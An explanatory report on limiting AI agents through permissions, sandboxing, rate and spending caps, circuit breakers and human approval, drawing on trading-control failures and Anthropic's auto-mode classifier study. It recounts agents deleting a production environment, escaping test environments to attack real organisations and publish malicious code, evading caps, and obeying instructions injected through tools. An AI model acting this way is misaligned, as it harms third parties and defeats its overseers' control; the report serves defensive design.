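In a disputed incident at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, an AI agent worked with an engineer's permissions. The Financial Times, citing four people familiar with the matter, reported that engineers let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, change a system that customers use to examine their cloud costs. The agent decided to "delete and recreate the environment", and the service was interrupted for 13 hours. Employees told the newspaper that Amazon treated its AI tools as extensions of their operators and gave them the same permissions. The engineers also did not require approval from a second person, although they normally would have.

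Amazon disputes the cause, attributing the disruption to user error, specifically a misconfigured role. It argues that the same could have happened with any developer tool or manual action. It adds that the event affected one service in one of its 39 regions and that no customers asked about it. Amazon had told the Financial Times that Kiro requests authorisation by default, but the engineer had "broader permissions than expected".

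The newspaper reported at least two AWS outages involving AI tools. Amazon called the claim of a second AWS event "entirely false", and a spokesperson later told GeekWire that the other event had happened elsewhere in Amazon.

The two accounts of the December incident differ, but in both, permissions were wider than they should have been. Amazon is right that an engineer with the same role could have deleted the environment by hand, but an engineer would probably have hesitated before deleting a system that customers were using. Organisations leave many people's permissions broad because they count on that hesitation. Those permissions are no longer safe if an agent inherits them and does not hesitate. Amazon said it had seen no evidence that AI tools make such mistakes more often than people, but gave no figures.

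Amazon responded by training staff and requiring peer review before anyone gets access to production systems, the ones customers depend on, which restores the check by a second person. Amazon mentions "numerous safeguards" but does not list the others, so it is unclear whether Kiro now has narrower permissions than the engineer who runs it.

### Tools and network connections

A tool can restrict an agent more tightly than the agent's account does. If the purchasing agent's only tool for the order database runs any command the account allows, the agent can try anything from reading prices to deleting old orders. With a tool that accepts only a product number, a quantity and a supplier, it can make far fewer kinds of mistake.

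The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners recommend keeping a list of approved tools and their permitted versions, since an update can change what a tool does. They also note that agents choose tools partly by their descriptions and more often pick tools whose descriptions are persuasive. An attacker can exploit this by publishing a malicious tool with a name similar to a legitimate tool's. Even a tool that only fetches information can cause harm, because the text it returns may contain instructions that the model then carries out using its other tools.

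The purchasing agent also needs a network connection to place the order. A sandbox is an isolated computing environment that controls what the programs inside it can reach. The NCSC advises organisations to block all connections from the sandbox where possible, then permit only those the agent needs. The purchasing agent might need the purchasing system, the stock database and the ordering sites of 30 suppliers. If an agent searches the web for new suppliers, nobody could list every site it will need. The NCSC suggests a proxy that holds unusual connections until a person approves them.

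According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*, the NCSC's earlier advice recommended least privilege and temporary credentials. In August it added a four-level scale for network restrictions, which runs from an agent that can contact anything to one that has no external connection and whose model runs on local machines. A similar scale for computing runs from an agent that shares a machine with other work to one on dedicated hardware. The joint guidance of May also recommends isolation but has no such scale. A scale allows a risk committee to require a specific level for each kind of agent, and someone can then check whether an agent meets it. The highest network level would be useless for most purchasing agents, because they have to contact suppliers.

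The NCSC also urges organisations to make their agents' activity easy for outsiders to trace, for example by using internet addresses that anyone can look up. If the purchasing agent floods a supplier's website with requests, the supplier can then find out whom to contact. This is a useful addition to the May guidance, which is mainly about protecting the organisation that runs the agent.

Accounts of the NCSC's advice differ on when a sandbox is necessary. Professional Security's *NCSC, comments on agentic AI* and Turner both report that organisations should always use one, while Infosecurity Magazine reports that the NCSC recommends one for higher-risk deployments. Turner adds that the NCSC wrote mainly for organisations building environments for highly autonomous agents. A small firm that switches on an agent inside its office software usually cannot build a sandbox around it, so it has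 to ask the supplier what the agent can reach.

### Anthropic's test environments

Anthropic tests the hacking skills of its Claude models in environments that it had believed were cut off from the internet. In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), it disclosed that models had got out of some of these environments, or gone online while working with them, and broken into the systems of three real organisations.

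The tests asked a model to break into a fictional target and retrieve hidden information. The instructions stated that it had no internet access, but the connection was open because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its evaluation partner, Irregular, and neither company knew. In one test, the fictional target shared its name with a real company's website. In four runs, the model attacked the real company, and it obtained credentials and access to a database containing several hundred rows of live data. In another test, a model published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry programmers use to install Python code, and 15 real systems ran it.

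The organisations' own boundaries also failed. The models got in with basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords and services that required no login. Anthropic had reached two of the organisations by the time of its disclosure, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, from January, that its first search had missed. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as severe. Anthropic found the open connection several months later, when it could only notify the victims. This delay supports a point made by Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of the NCSC, that relying on detection after the fact is not enough.

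In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment (how well the models' behaviour matches what their developers intend). By September, it had concluded that the models had also explained away evidence that the internet was real and had acted recklessly. It still believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. That is the company's own judgement, but it is hard to dispute because the models went through an open connection and did not have to break out.

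OpenAI's agents did break out of their isolated environment in July, by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in it. Closing the connection would probably have been enough in Anthropic's case, but containing a persistent and capable agent may require more than one barrier.

Anthropic acknowledged in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It now asks outside testers to block internet access by default, permit only the connection to the model, and store the keys for that connection outside the environment. Testers must verify this configuration before every evaluation. They should also have the model try to escape, under close human supervision, before the real test begins. Prompts should state boundaries as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims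 about the environment that may be false.

An ordinary deployer can fairly easily do the same check before each run. Someone tries to open a website that is not on the approved list from inside the purchasing agent's environment. If the page loads, the restriction is not being enforced.

The configuration error is more relevant to other organisations than the models' behaviour. Anthropic had told the models to attack a target and had run them without the safeguards of its released products. It considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use. Any organisation can mistakenly believe that a connection is closed, especially if another company runs the environment.

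Some agents need internet access to do their work, so the deployer has to restrict what they may do on each site, which takes far more work than closing the connection. In one test, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took unauthorised actions online. AISI noticed on 28 July, when its monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. Staff found that the agent had proposed a malicious change to a real open-source project. AISI had disabled the model's filters and stresses that the public does not get models in this condition.

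### Changes to records and access that grows after approval

The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners recommend separating duties, so that one agent plans the work, another reads information and a third makes changes. At the retailer, the agent that reads suppliers' emails would not be able to create orders, because an order in the purchasing system changes the company's records. A forged instruction in an email would have to get past a second agent before it could lead to an order. The handover between agents should probably consist of fixed fields, such as a product number and a quantity, because free text could contain the forged instruction.

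The agencies also advise organisations to run agents where they cannot write to logs, and to stop them from changing their own privileges. Otherwise, an agent could remove the other restrictions or erase evidence that it had done something wrong.

Their procurement scenario combines most of these problems. An attacker takes over a minor tool and, through it, gains the procurement agent's broad access. The organisation had granted that access to reduce friction and evaluated it only once, at initial deployment. Other agents gradually came to rely on the procurement agent after that evaluation.

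An AI agent's reach can grow while its formal permissions stay the same. If a payment agent begins to treat a procurement agent's orders as sufficient reason to pay, the procurement agent's permission to order becomes, in effect, permission to pay. The list of account permissions will still match what the organisation first approved, so a reviewer also has to find out which other systems act on the agent's output without checking it.

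Several restrictions could have limited the damage. If the minor tool had run under its own account, with access only to what it needed, the attacker would have gained very little. If the agent had been unable to approve payments, the attacker would also have had to deceive another person or system. Network restrictions would have helped less, because the payments would have gone through the company's normal banking connection.

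To make the misuse visible, the logs would have to record which tool or person started each request, as well as the trusted agent that carried it out. When one agent delegates to another, the agencies recommend recording the chain of permission grants, with an expiry time for each.

### How much harm the restrictions prevent

The joint guidance and the NCSC's advice are expert opinion, which is valuable in a field this new, but the agencies do not measure how much harm any restriction prevents. They acknowledge in the May guidance that current security evaluations of agents only partly capture real conditions and can miss critical problems. The NCSC expects effective practices to change as the evidence develops.

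The incidents are real, but incident reports cannot show how often the same restriction worked elsewhere. In July, Anthropic identified six runs among the 141,006 it had reviewed, or about one in 23,500. That rate does not measure the risk from an open connection, because there was no comparison group of identical tests with the connection closed. It also comes from tests in which the model's task was to attack something. Lowenstein Sandler, a US law firm, sensibly holds that the disclosures from Anthropic and OpenAI do not establish a pattern across the industry, but do show that the risk is no longer hypothetical.

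Anthropic has some evidence on whether better models would make restrictions unnecessary. In September it reported results from a simulated version of the hacking test in which the only solution lay outside the permitted targets. Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic is cautious about how far the results apply outside a simulation, but even if they do apply, the improvement would be a poor reason to remove restrictions.

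Part of the case for restrictions can be made without an experiment. If the purchasing agent's account has no right to approve payments, and the payment system enforces this correctly, the agent cannot approve a payment from that account. It is uncertain how often organisations set up the restriction correctly, how often an agent finds another route, and how much harm it would have done with broader access. Anthropic's internal review is discouraging about setup. It found various misconfigured sandboxes that its models had made use of, even though Anthropic has more security expertise than most deployers. None of these cases led to a compromise of outside systems.

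A good study would test the same agent on the same tasks and under the same attacks, once with broad permissions and once with narrow ones, and measure both the work it completed and the harm it did. To be useful to ordinary deployers, it should use tasks like ordering stock or answering customers, because hacking tests may overstate how hard agents try to exceed their limits and how much damage they do.

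### Whether narrow permissions remove the benefit of agents

Companies buy agents to hand over a whole task without planning each step. If someone has to foresee every tool, site and record the agent will need, the company loses much of that benefit, and a conventional program might do the job more cheaply.

Some evidence suggests that companies already give up part of the benefit. *Businesses put up guard rails in deploying AI, prioritise governance* (Das and Aryan, 2026) reports on a survey of 500 enterprises by Infosys, an IT services company, and the research firm HfS. Only 12% were comfortable giving agents broad access to sensitive data. Almost 60% said their most advanced agents did simple, rules-based work, and 16% had deployed agents across the whole enterprise. The survey's report concludes that containment, not model capability, currently limits the use of agents.

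That conclusion supports the objection, but the figures are weaker evidence than they look because they show how companies feel about access and what their agents do, not what the agents would have earned with broader permissions. Some companies may use agents for simple work because agents do that work reliably. Infosys also sells services to companies adopting AI, so it has an interest in presenting governance as what those companies lack.

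The objection also applies to some restrictions much more than to others. Separate accounts, expiring credentials and proxies that hold the keys take work to set up but leave the agent able to do the same tasks, whereas restrictions on tools, connections and records rule some tasks out. For example, an agent that may visit only approved websites can't find a cheaper supplier that nobody at the company has heard of.

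Until standards mature, the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners want organisations to put containment and reversibility ahead of efficiency. That seems right for an agent with access to payments or customer records, but less convincing for one that summarises public web pages and can't change anything, since its mistakes would do little harm.

One compromise is to divide the work among specialised agents that each have a narrow scope. Sharda Tickoo of the security company TrendAI told Das and Aryan about the choice between such agents and one "super agent". The specialised agents can together still do most of the same tasks, but the company has to watch what they can do in combination.

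Restrictions can also be too tight. Anthropic warns that agents that cannot complete a task often look for other ways to do it, which makes them more likely to exceed their permitted scope. If the purchasing agent cannot reach a supplier's ordering site, it might email the order and bypass the €5,000 check in the purchasing system. The warning comes from hacking tests, which reward persistence, so the problem may be smaller in office work. Still, an agent needs a way to stop and hand a blocked task to a person, and the agencies recommend making that the default when an agent is uncertain.

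Refused requests can also help a deployer decide which permissions to widen. Suppose the purchasing system refuses 60 of the agent's requests in a month. Fifty are orders to a new supplier that the buyers have since approved, so the company can add that supplier to the list. The other ten are attempts to change a supplier's bank details. The company should not grant that permission and should find out where those requests came from.

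## Limiting speed and volume

An agent with narrow permissions can still do a lot of damage by repeating one permitted action. Suppose an online shop's AI agent can only refund customers, up to €200 at a time. One mistaken refund hardly matters, but if a fault makes the agent refund everyone who writes in, the cost depends on how fast it works and how long the fault lasts.

### The most a fault can cost

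The shop can work out an upper bound on the loss in advance:

value per action × actions per minute × (detection time + stopping time) + value of actions already queued

Detection time runs from the start of a fault until someone, or a monitor, recognises it. Stopping time runs from then until the system can take no further action. If the agent can issue 30 refunds a minute, and the shop needs 40 minutes to notice a fault and 5 to stop it, the most it can lose is:

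€200 × 30 × 45 = €270,000

This assumes that no refunds are waiting in the payment system when someone switches off the agent. If 500 are waiting and the system still pays them, the loss could be €100,000 higher.

The result is an upper bound only if every figure in the formula is a maximum. If the average refund is €60, using the average would give €81,000, but a faulty agent might refund the full €200 every time. The shop can measure its stopping time in a drill, but it can only estimate how long a fault might go unnoticed. An estimate of 40 minutes may be realistic on a Tuesday morning but far too short on a Sunday night. The formula is therefore better for comparing controls than for predicting losses.

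### Rate caps

A rate cap limits how many actions a system can take in a given period. The shop can calculate a suitable cap from the loss it is willing to accept. If that is €20,000, the agent may issue at most 20,000 ÷ (200 × 45), or about 2.2, refunds a minute. With a cap of 2 a minute, the most the shop can lose in 45 minutes is €18,000.

That holds only if the payment system refuses the excess requests. If it queues them instead, 28 of the faulty agent's 30 refund requests pile up every minute. After 45 minutes, 1,260 refunds worth €252,000 are waiting. If the shop stops the agent but doesn't clear the queue, it eventually pays out the same €270,000 as it would have without a cap.

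A slow fault may also take longer to notice. Thirty refunds a minute would soon show in the shop's bank balance, but staff might mistake two a minute for normal activity on a busy day. At the capped rate, the loss reaches €270,000 after eleven and a quarter hours, so the cap is of little use if nobody checks the refunds until the next day.

A limit of two commands a minute achieves very little if the agent can refund a whole list of customers with one command. Similarly, an email to 10,000 people is one action for the mail program. The payment system should therefore count refunds toward the cap, and the mail system should count recipients.

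### Cumulative caps

A cumulative cap limits the total that a system can commit, however fast it works. At full speed, the faulty agent would reach a €20,000 cap in 3 minutes and 20 seconds and could then refund nothing more. The shop would lose no more than €20,000 even if nobody noticed the fault for a week, provided the cap stayed in place until a person renewed it.

Most organisations probably want the cap to renew daily so that the agent can keep working. Detection time then matters again, because a fault that lasts ten days can cost €200,000. If the count resets at midnight, an agent that goes wrong shortly before then can spend €20,000 on each side of midnight, or €40,000 in less than seven minutes. A cap on spending over any 24-hour period avoids this.

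Cumulative caps are especially useful against small, steady costs. Suppose an agent gets stuck on Friday at 6 p.m. and keeps sending the same question to a paid AI model, 60 times a minute at €0.40 each. By Monday at 9 a.m. it would have spent €90,720. With a daily limit of €500, the agent would stop after about 21 minutes each day and spend at most €2,000 by Monday morning.

The system that enforces the cap must count all the money the agent has committed, including payments still in progress. If the total rises only when the bank confirms a refund an hour later, the agent can commit €360,000 before the total includes the first refund.

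If the shop runs five copies of the agent, the same fault will probably affect all of them, because they use the same model and instructions. The table shows the most they could refund in 45 minutes:

| Control | One agent | Five agents with separate caps | Five agents with a shared cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | €270,000 | €1,350,000 | €1,350,000 |
| 2 refunds a minute | €18,000 | €90,000 | €18,000 |
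| €20,000 in total | €20,000 | €100,000 | €20,000 |

A shared cap needs one counter that all five agents must go through, which in practice means putting it in the payment system. With a shared cap, one faulty agent can use up the whole allowance and leave the other four unable to work. The shop can reduce this risk by also capping each agent individually, for example at €8,000 under the shared €20,000.

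### Circuit breakers

A circuit breaker is an automatic rule that halts or slows a system when a measurement crosses a set limit. The measurement is often a sign of trouble, such as an unusual number of refunds or several refunds to the same card, so a breaker can react well before the system reaches its cap. If the shop normally pays ten refunds an hour and the breaker halts the agent at 30, a fault at full speed lasts one minute and costs €6,000.

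A circuit breaker catches only faults that change what it measures. If the agent pays the usual number of refunds to the wrong customers, a breaker that counts refunds will not trip. The breaker also depends on reliable data. If the refund count is missing and the breaker treats it as zero, the agent can continue without any limit, so it is safer to halt the agent when the data stop.

People respond to false alarms by raising the threshold or having the agent restart automatically, and both weaken the limit. If the agent restarts after ten minutes with its count back at zero, the fault produces five bursts of 30 refunds in 45 minutes and costs €30,000 instead of €6,000.

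A sudden halt can also do harm. If an agent replaces a customer's order by cancelling the old one and then placing a new one, a circuit breaker that stops it between the two steps leaves the customer with no order. A well-designed breaker would let the agent finish a pair of actions it had started.

### Knight Capital, August 2012

Automated trading probably has the longest public record of controls on speed and volume. Regulators have required them for more than a decade and publish detailed accounts of serious failures.

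Knight Capital was a US broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. On 1 August 2012, a software error caused it to lose more than $460 million. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) described the events in its 2013 settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, which Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings.

Knight's order router, SMARS, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. After a faulty software release, one of its eight servers still ran old code that no longer tracked whether an order had been filled, so it kept sending more. The router sent millions of orders in about 45 minutes while processing 212 small customer orders, resulting in 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own.

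The trades averaged only about 100 shares, and each eventually cost Knight about $115, so a limit on order size would probably have stopped very few of them. Knight needed a limit on the total, but it had no firm-wide limit that automatically blocked orders. Many of the unwanted positions collected in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to the router. At a steady pace, the positions would have grown by about $2.5 million a second.

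Even a generous cap would have reduced Knight's loss. At that pace, a firm-wide limit of $100 million would have stopped the router after about 40 seconds. If Knight had then lost the same share of its position as it actually did, we can roughly estimate the loss at $7 million.

The SEC found other gaps. Knight did not compare the orders leaving the router with those entering it, a check that would have revealed that 212 orders had become millions. Its main risk monitor could not block orders and relied on staff knowing the limits by heart. Staff also had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system, and one attempted repair spread the fault to the other seven servers.

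Knight had some automatic controls. The router rejected orders priced more than 9.5% away from the market, but this check did not cover orders that arrived before the market opened, which included all 212 orders. One trading group had strategies that shut down automatically when their profits or losses exceeded a limit. The router had no such circuit breaker, although the firm could evidently build one.

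This happened more than a year after the US market access rule, which requires such controls, began to apply in July 2011. Knight had reviewed its compliance and concluded that it met the rule. In that review, it mainly listed its existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, but did not consider what would happen if the router malfunctioned. Knight agreed to pay $12 million in the first enforcement action under the rule (SEC, 2013). The penalty was small compared with the trading loss, which suggests that the risk of such losses gives firms a much stronger reason than fines to limit their systems.

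### Citigroup in London, May 2022

On 2 May 2022, a UK bank holiday, a Citigroup trader in London wanted to sell $58 million of European shares. According to the *Final Notice* (2024) of the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates conduct in the UK's financial markets, the trader typed 58 million into the quantity field instead of the value field. This created a $444 billion basket of orders in 349 stocks.

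Citigroup had several layers of control, and the notice gives figures for each:

| What happened | Orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| The trader created the basket | 349 | $444 billion |
| Hard blocks cancelled orders before they reached the trading system | 58 | $248 billion |
| The trading system rejected orders because of missing data or closed markets | 7 | $7 billion |
| Automatic controls suspended orders during trading | 242 | $163 billion |
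| Orders remained free to trade until the trader cancelled them | 42 | $24.6 billion |

Citigroup sold $1.4 billion of shares across 283 orders before the trader cancelled the basket. Several European share indices fell sharply for a few minutes, and the firm lost $48 million.

A hard block is a limit that a trader cannot override, while a soft block is a warning that the trader can dismiss. Citigroup's order-entry system showed 711 warnings in one box, and only the first 18 lines were visible without scrolling. The trader dismissed all the soft blocks together. One of them concerned the total value of the basket but did not show that value because market data were missing.

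The system had a hard block of $2 billion for each stock but none for the basket as a whole, so a basket of 349 stocks could be worth up to $698 billion. Citigroup's equivalent desk in New York had had a hard block on the whole basket since 2013, set at $4 billion at the time of the error. The FCA concluded that the same control in London would have stopped every order. This is the clearest evidence in either case for a cumulative cap, since the company already used one for the same kind of work.

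A circuit breaker also failed because of its setting. It suspended trading in a stock if the price moved too far after the order arrived. Citigroup had raised the threshold from 5% to 15% in March 2020, when the pandemic made markets volatile, and did not review it again until after the error. At 15%, it suspended only eight orders.

The slow pace of trading probably prevented a much larger loss. The trader had chosen an algorithm that spreads sales over the day, so in the 14 minutes before the cancellation it sold less than 1% of the $189 billion it had received. It was designed to get a good average price, but it worked like a rate cap. The trader, not the teams responsible for monitoring, noticed the mistake.

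The FCA fined Citigroup £27,766,200. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises the financial soundness of large UK firms, imposed another £33,880,000 in its own *Final Notice* (2024). Both fines included a 30% discount for settling. The PRA had repeatedly warned the firm about its trading controls since 2018. It also criticised the firm for testing its systems one at a time, without following an order through all of them. According to 11KBW (2024), the barristers' chambers of a lawyer who advised the PRA, this was the PRA's first enforcement action under its algorithmic trading rules.

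Both cases come from enforcement files, which overrepresent failures because regulators usually have nothing to publish when a cap stops a mistake. The Citigroup notice is more informative than most because it also records what the controls blocked. However, the $248 billion is not a measure of avoided loss, because much of it would not have sold before the trader noticed the error.

### What the trading rules require

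The US market access rule (*§ 240.15c3–5* in the 2011 edition of the Code of Federal Regulations) applies to brokers that can send orders directly to an exchange. It requires controls that reject orders that would take the firm, or any of its customers, over a preset credit or capital limit. The controls must also reject orders whose price or size is out of range, either singly or over a short period, and orders that look like duplicates. The broker must keep direct and exclusive control of these financial checks and review them at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply with the rule.

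The rule does not explicitly require a kill switch, but the European Union does. Under a regulation known as RTS 6 (European Commission, 2016), an investment firm must be able to cancel any or all of its outstanding orders immediately. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's markets supervisor, explained in *Kill functionality* (2017) that a single decision by the firm must be enough to withdraw all its orders, though this need not be done with a single button.

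RTS 6 also describes the caps in more detail than the US rule. Before using a trading algorithm, a firm must limit the price, value and number of its orders, the positions it can build up and the number of markets it can send orders to. Checks before each order must include caps on value, volume and the number of messages. The firm must count an order towards these limits as soon as it sends the order, which prevents the kind of delay in the refund example.

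RTS 6 also requires the trading system to switch itself off after a set number of repeated executions and stay off until a designated member of staff turns it back on. Every year, the firm must assess its algorithms and controls and test whether they can handle twice the highest volume of the previous six months.

The non-binding *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (February 2026) explains how ESMA expects firms to apply these rules. It treats hard blocks as mandatory and strongly recommends soft blocks. Traders should not be able to get round a hard block by splitting an order into smaller ones. To dismiss a soft block, they should have to take an active step, such as entering the order details again, which might have led Citigroup's trader to recheck the order.

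According to the same briefing, trading by AI is not currently a high-risk use under the AI Act. An AI system that trades shares therefore needs no conformity assessment under the Act, but it must have hard caps. Once the high-risk rules apply, a credit-scoring system will need a conformity assessment but not hard caps.

Some firms still have weak controls despite the rules. ESMA reports that most firms examined by national regulators in 2024 had pre-trade checks, but their practices were often inconsistent and "not always robust". The FCA checked a sample of trading firms against RTS 6 in its *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025). According to the law firm Reed Smith's *FCA multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls*, the weaknesses the FCA found included outdated documents and unclear ownership of controls. If specialised firms under supervision struggle to maintain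 their caps, an ordinary deployer should expect the same problems.

### What carries over to AI agents

The same design works well for AI agents. A payment system can check a refund before paying it, just as a broker's system checks an order before it reaches an exchange. Both checks work even if nobody understands the reason for the request. The deployer should also control the limit. If only the agent's supplier can see or change the limit, the deployer cannot set it to match the loss they can bear or be sure that it still applies.

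The broker's method of measuring exposure is harder to transfer to AI systems. Shares have a market price, so a broker can add up thousands of different trades in dollars and see its exposure within seconds. Many decisions by AI systems have no price. If an agent that screens job applications wrongly rejects ten people a minute for 45 minutes, the formula gives 450 rejected applicants. The deployer can use that number to set a cap, but it does not measure how much harm the rejections did. As with totals of authority, the deployer needs separate caps for euros and rejections.

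Trading mistakes are also easier to correct than hiring mistakes. Knight could sell the shares it had bought and calculate its loss. An organisation that has sent 450 rejections can write to the applicants again, but some may have accepted other jobs.

A limit on the number of actions can contain repeated errors, but it does not prevent a serious error that consists of a single action. In the AWS disruption of December 2025, for example, the coding agent decided to delete and recreate an environment. Guarding against such actions calls for narrow permissions or approval by a person.

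The Hugging Face incident of July 2026 is closer to a case of bulk activity. The agents exchanged only about 58 messages and files per agent over roughly a week, or eight a day, so a cap on each agent would probably not have been triggered. A shared cap on messages between agents could have stopped the exchange early, but only if it also covered their unauthorised message board.

Agents may also look for ways around a cap, unlike Knight's router, which followed faulty code and had no other route to the market. An AI agent that cannot refund €600 in one payment might try three payments of €200. ESMA has a similar concern that traders will split their orders. A cumulative cap for each customer would stop this, but the agent could still send the customer a gift card instead unless gift cards count towards the same total.

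The trading cases therefore support shared, automatic caps on actions that are frequent and easy to count, such as payments, orders, messages and changes to records. They are much less useful for deciding how high to set those caps, because trading firms can draw on years of prices and volumes, while a company with a new agent may have only a few weeks of ordinary use to go by.

### Whether caps delay useful work and urgent defence

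Caps get in the way most when demand is unusual, because a legitimate surge in activity raises the count just as a fault would. Suppose the online shop recalls a faulty heater and owes refunds to 3,000 customers. At 30 a minute, the agent could pay them in 100 minutes. With a cap of 2 a minute, it would need 25 hours, and a total cap of €20,000 would stop it long before then.

This delay is a real drawback, but usually a smaller one than it first appears. Most customers can wait a day for a refund, and the shop knows about the recall before the agent starts paying, so someone can raise the cap for those 3,000 order numbers and leave it in place for everything else. RTS 6 similarly lets a firm submit orders that its controls have blocked, but only in exceptional circumstances, temporarily and for a specific trade. The risk management function must check the exception, and a designated person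 must authorise it.

An exception should also expire automatically. Citigroup had a good reason to loosen its price control in March 2020, but the looser setting was still in place more than two years later.

The objection is stronger for urgent defence. Suppose a company uses an agent to disconnect infected computers from its network, and malicious software is spreading to ten more computers every minute. If the agent may disconnect only two a minute, the software will spread faster than the agent can contain it. Most of the company's computers could be infected before a person raises the cap, especially at night.

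But a defensive agent can be wrong too. Without a cap, a false alarm could lead it to disconnect all 600 of the company's computers within minutes, causing the kind of disruption it was meant to prevent. The company could let it disconnect up to 20 a minute, which is faster than the attack spreads, and require a person's approval after the first 100. It could also require approval before the agent disconnects any of a few critical machines, such as those that run medical equipment.

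The limit on each action should depend on how easy the action is to undo. Reconnecting a computer takes little time, so an agent can have a high limit on disconnecting computers. Wiping a computer may destroy the only copy of someone's work, so the limit on wiping should be very low, even during an attack.

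## Human approval of individual actions

An organisation can require a person's approval before an agent takes any action that could by itself cause serious harm, because a cap does not prevent a single serious error.

### The approval step

Suppose the retailer lets its purchasing agent place orders of up to €1,000 on its own but requires a buyer to approve larger ones. The agent proposes 200 kettles for €4,000. Software checks the order against the rule and holds it. A buyer reads a summary showing the supplier, product and price, then approves or rejects the order. If the buyer approves it, the software places it.

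The buyer's approval has to apply to the exact order the buyer saw. If the agent could switch the supplier after approval, it could place an order the buyer had not approved. The software should therefore store the details shown to the buyer and request approval again if any of them change.

Even if the software works, the buyer may approve a bad order. People tend to stop reading requests after hundreds of routine ones. The summary may also leave out an important fact, such as that 600 kettles are already in the warehouse, or the buyer may not have time to review the order.

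The time needed is the easiest of these to estimate. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) reports that people took a median of about 33 seconds to decide on an agent's request when the screen showed enough background to judge it properly. At that pace, a buyer could check 40 orders a day in 22 minutes. Checking the bank's refund agent, which makes up to 400 refunds a day, would take up to about 3 hours and 40 minutes a day. The bank's credit system makes 500 decisions a minute, so checking them all would need about 277 people working at once.

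### How people handle the requests

The best data come from software development, where agents are most common. For a long time, Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, asked users for approval by default before running commands or changing files. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these requests.

Anthropic takes this as a sign of approval fatigue, in which people who get repeated requests gradually pay less attention and start approving without reading. That may be right, but most of the requests are probably for safe commands, and a careful user would approve nearly all of those too.

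Users' settings are better evidence that people want to avoid permission requests. In June 2026, almost half of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some commands run without approval, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission requests switched off.

Experienced users also ask for fewer checks. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions with the company's agents. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while those with roughly 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. Interruptions rose from about 5% to 9% of work steps over the same range of experience.

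According to The Decoder, Anthropic says experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. But users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32% of interruptions). Another 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. The interruption rate is therefore a poor measure of how often people catch a dangerous action.

In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them and 21% approved by default. A third had become less careful over time. One interviewee felt that the requests defeated the purpose of working faster, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something". About three quarters said they looked more closely at requests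 to write, delete or gain higher privileges. These self-reports probably overstate how carefully people read.

### Anthropic's test of people against a classifier

In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier decides, in place of the user, which proposed actions are acceptable and which are dangerous. The classifier is a separate use of an AI model. Anthropic compared this mode with human approval before making it the default for most individual and team plans in August 2026.

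A research company recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ran, even if the tester approved the request.

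The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how the decisions overlapped, which gives the full breakdown:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

If every command had needed approval from both the tester and the classifier, they would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the classifier alone.

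The testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the classifier's block rate stayed flat. Fatigue explains only part of the problem, because most testers approved the dangerous command even when they had seen few requests.

The test has several weaknesses. Anthropic sells Claude Code and benefits if customers let it work for longer without stopping. The testers were not working on their own code and risked nothing, so a programmer changing an employer's live database would probably read more carefully. Anthropic does not say how many harmless commands the classifier blocked in this test, and a classifier that blocked everything would have caught all 1,053. It also does not say whether the timing of the dangerous request was random. If it was not, the testers who saw the request late may have differed from the others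 in ways besides fatigue.

The artificial setting probably doesn't explain all of the classifier's advantage, because people would have had to catch more than six times as many commands to match it.

Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. An AI model graded how much harm the agent had done and whether the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because users choose their own mode, and those who approve actions by hand may do so because their work is riskier.

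### What the classifier misses

Anthropic's earlier engineering article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, explains that the classifier receives only the user's messages and the agent's proposed commands. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that they cannot lead the classifier to approve a bad command. It also removes the contents of files and web pages, where an attacker could have hidden instructions.

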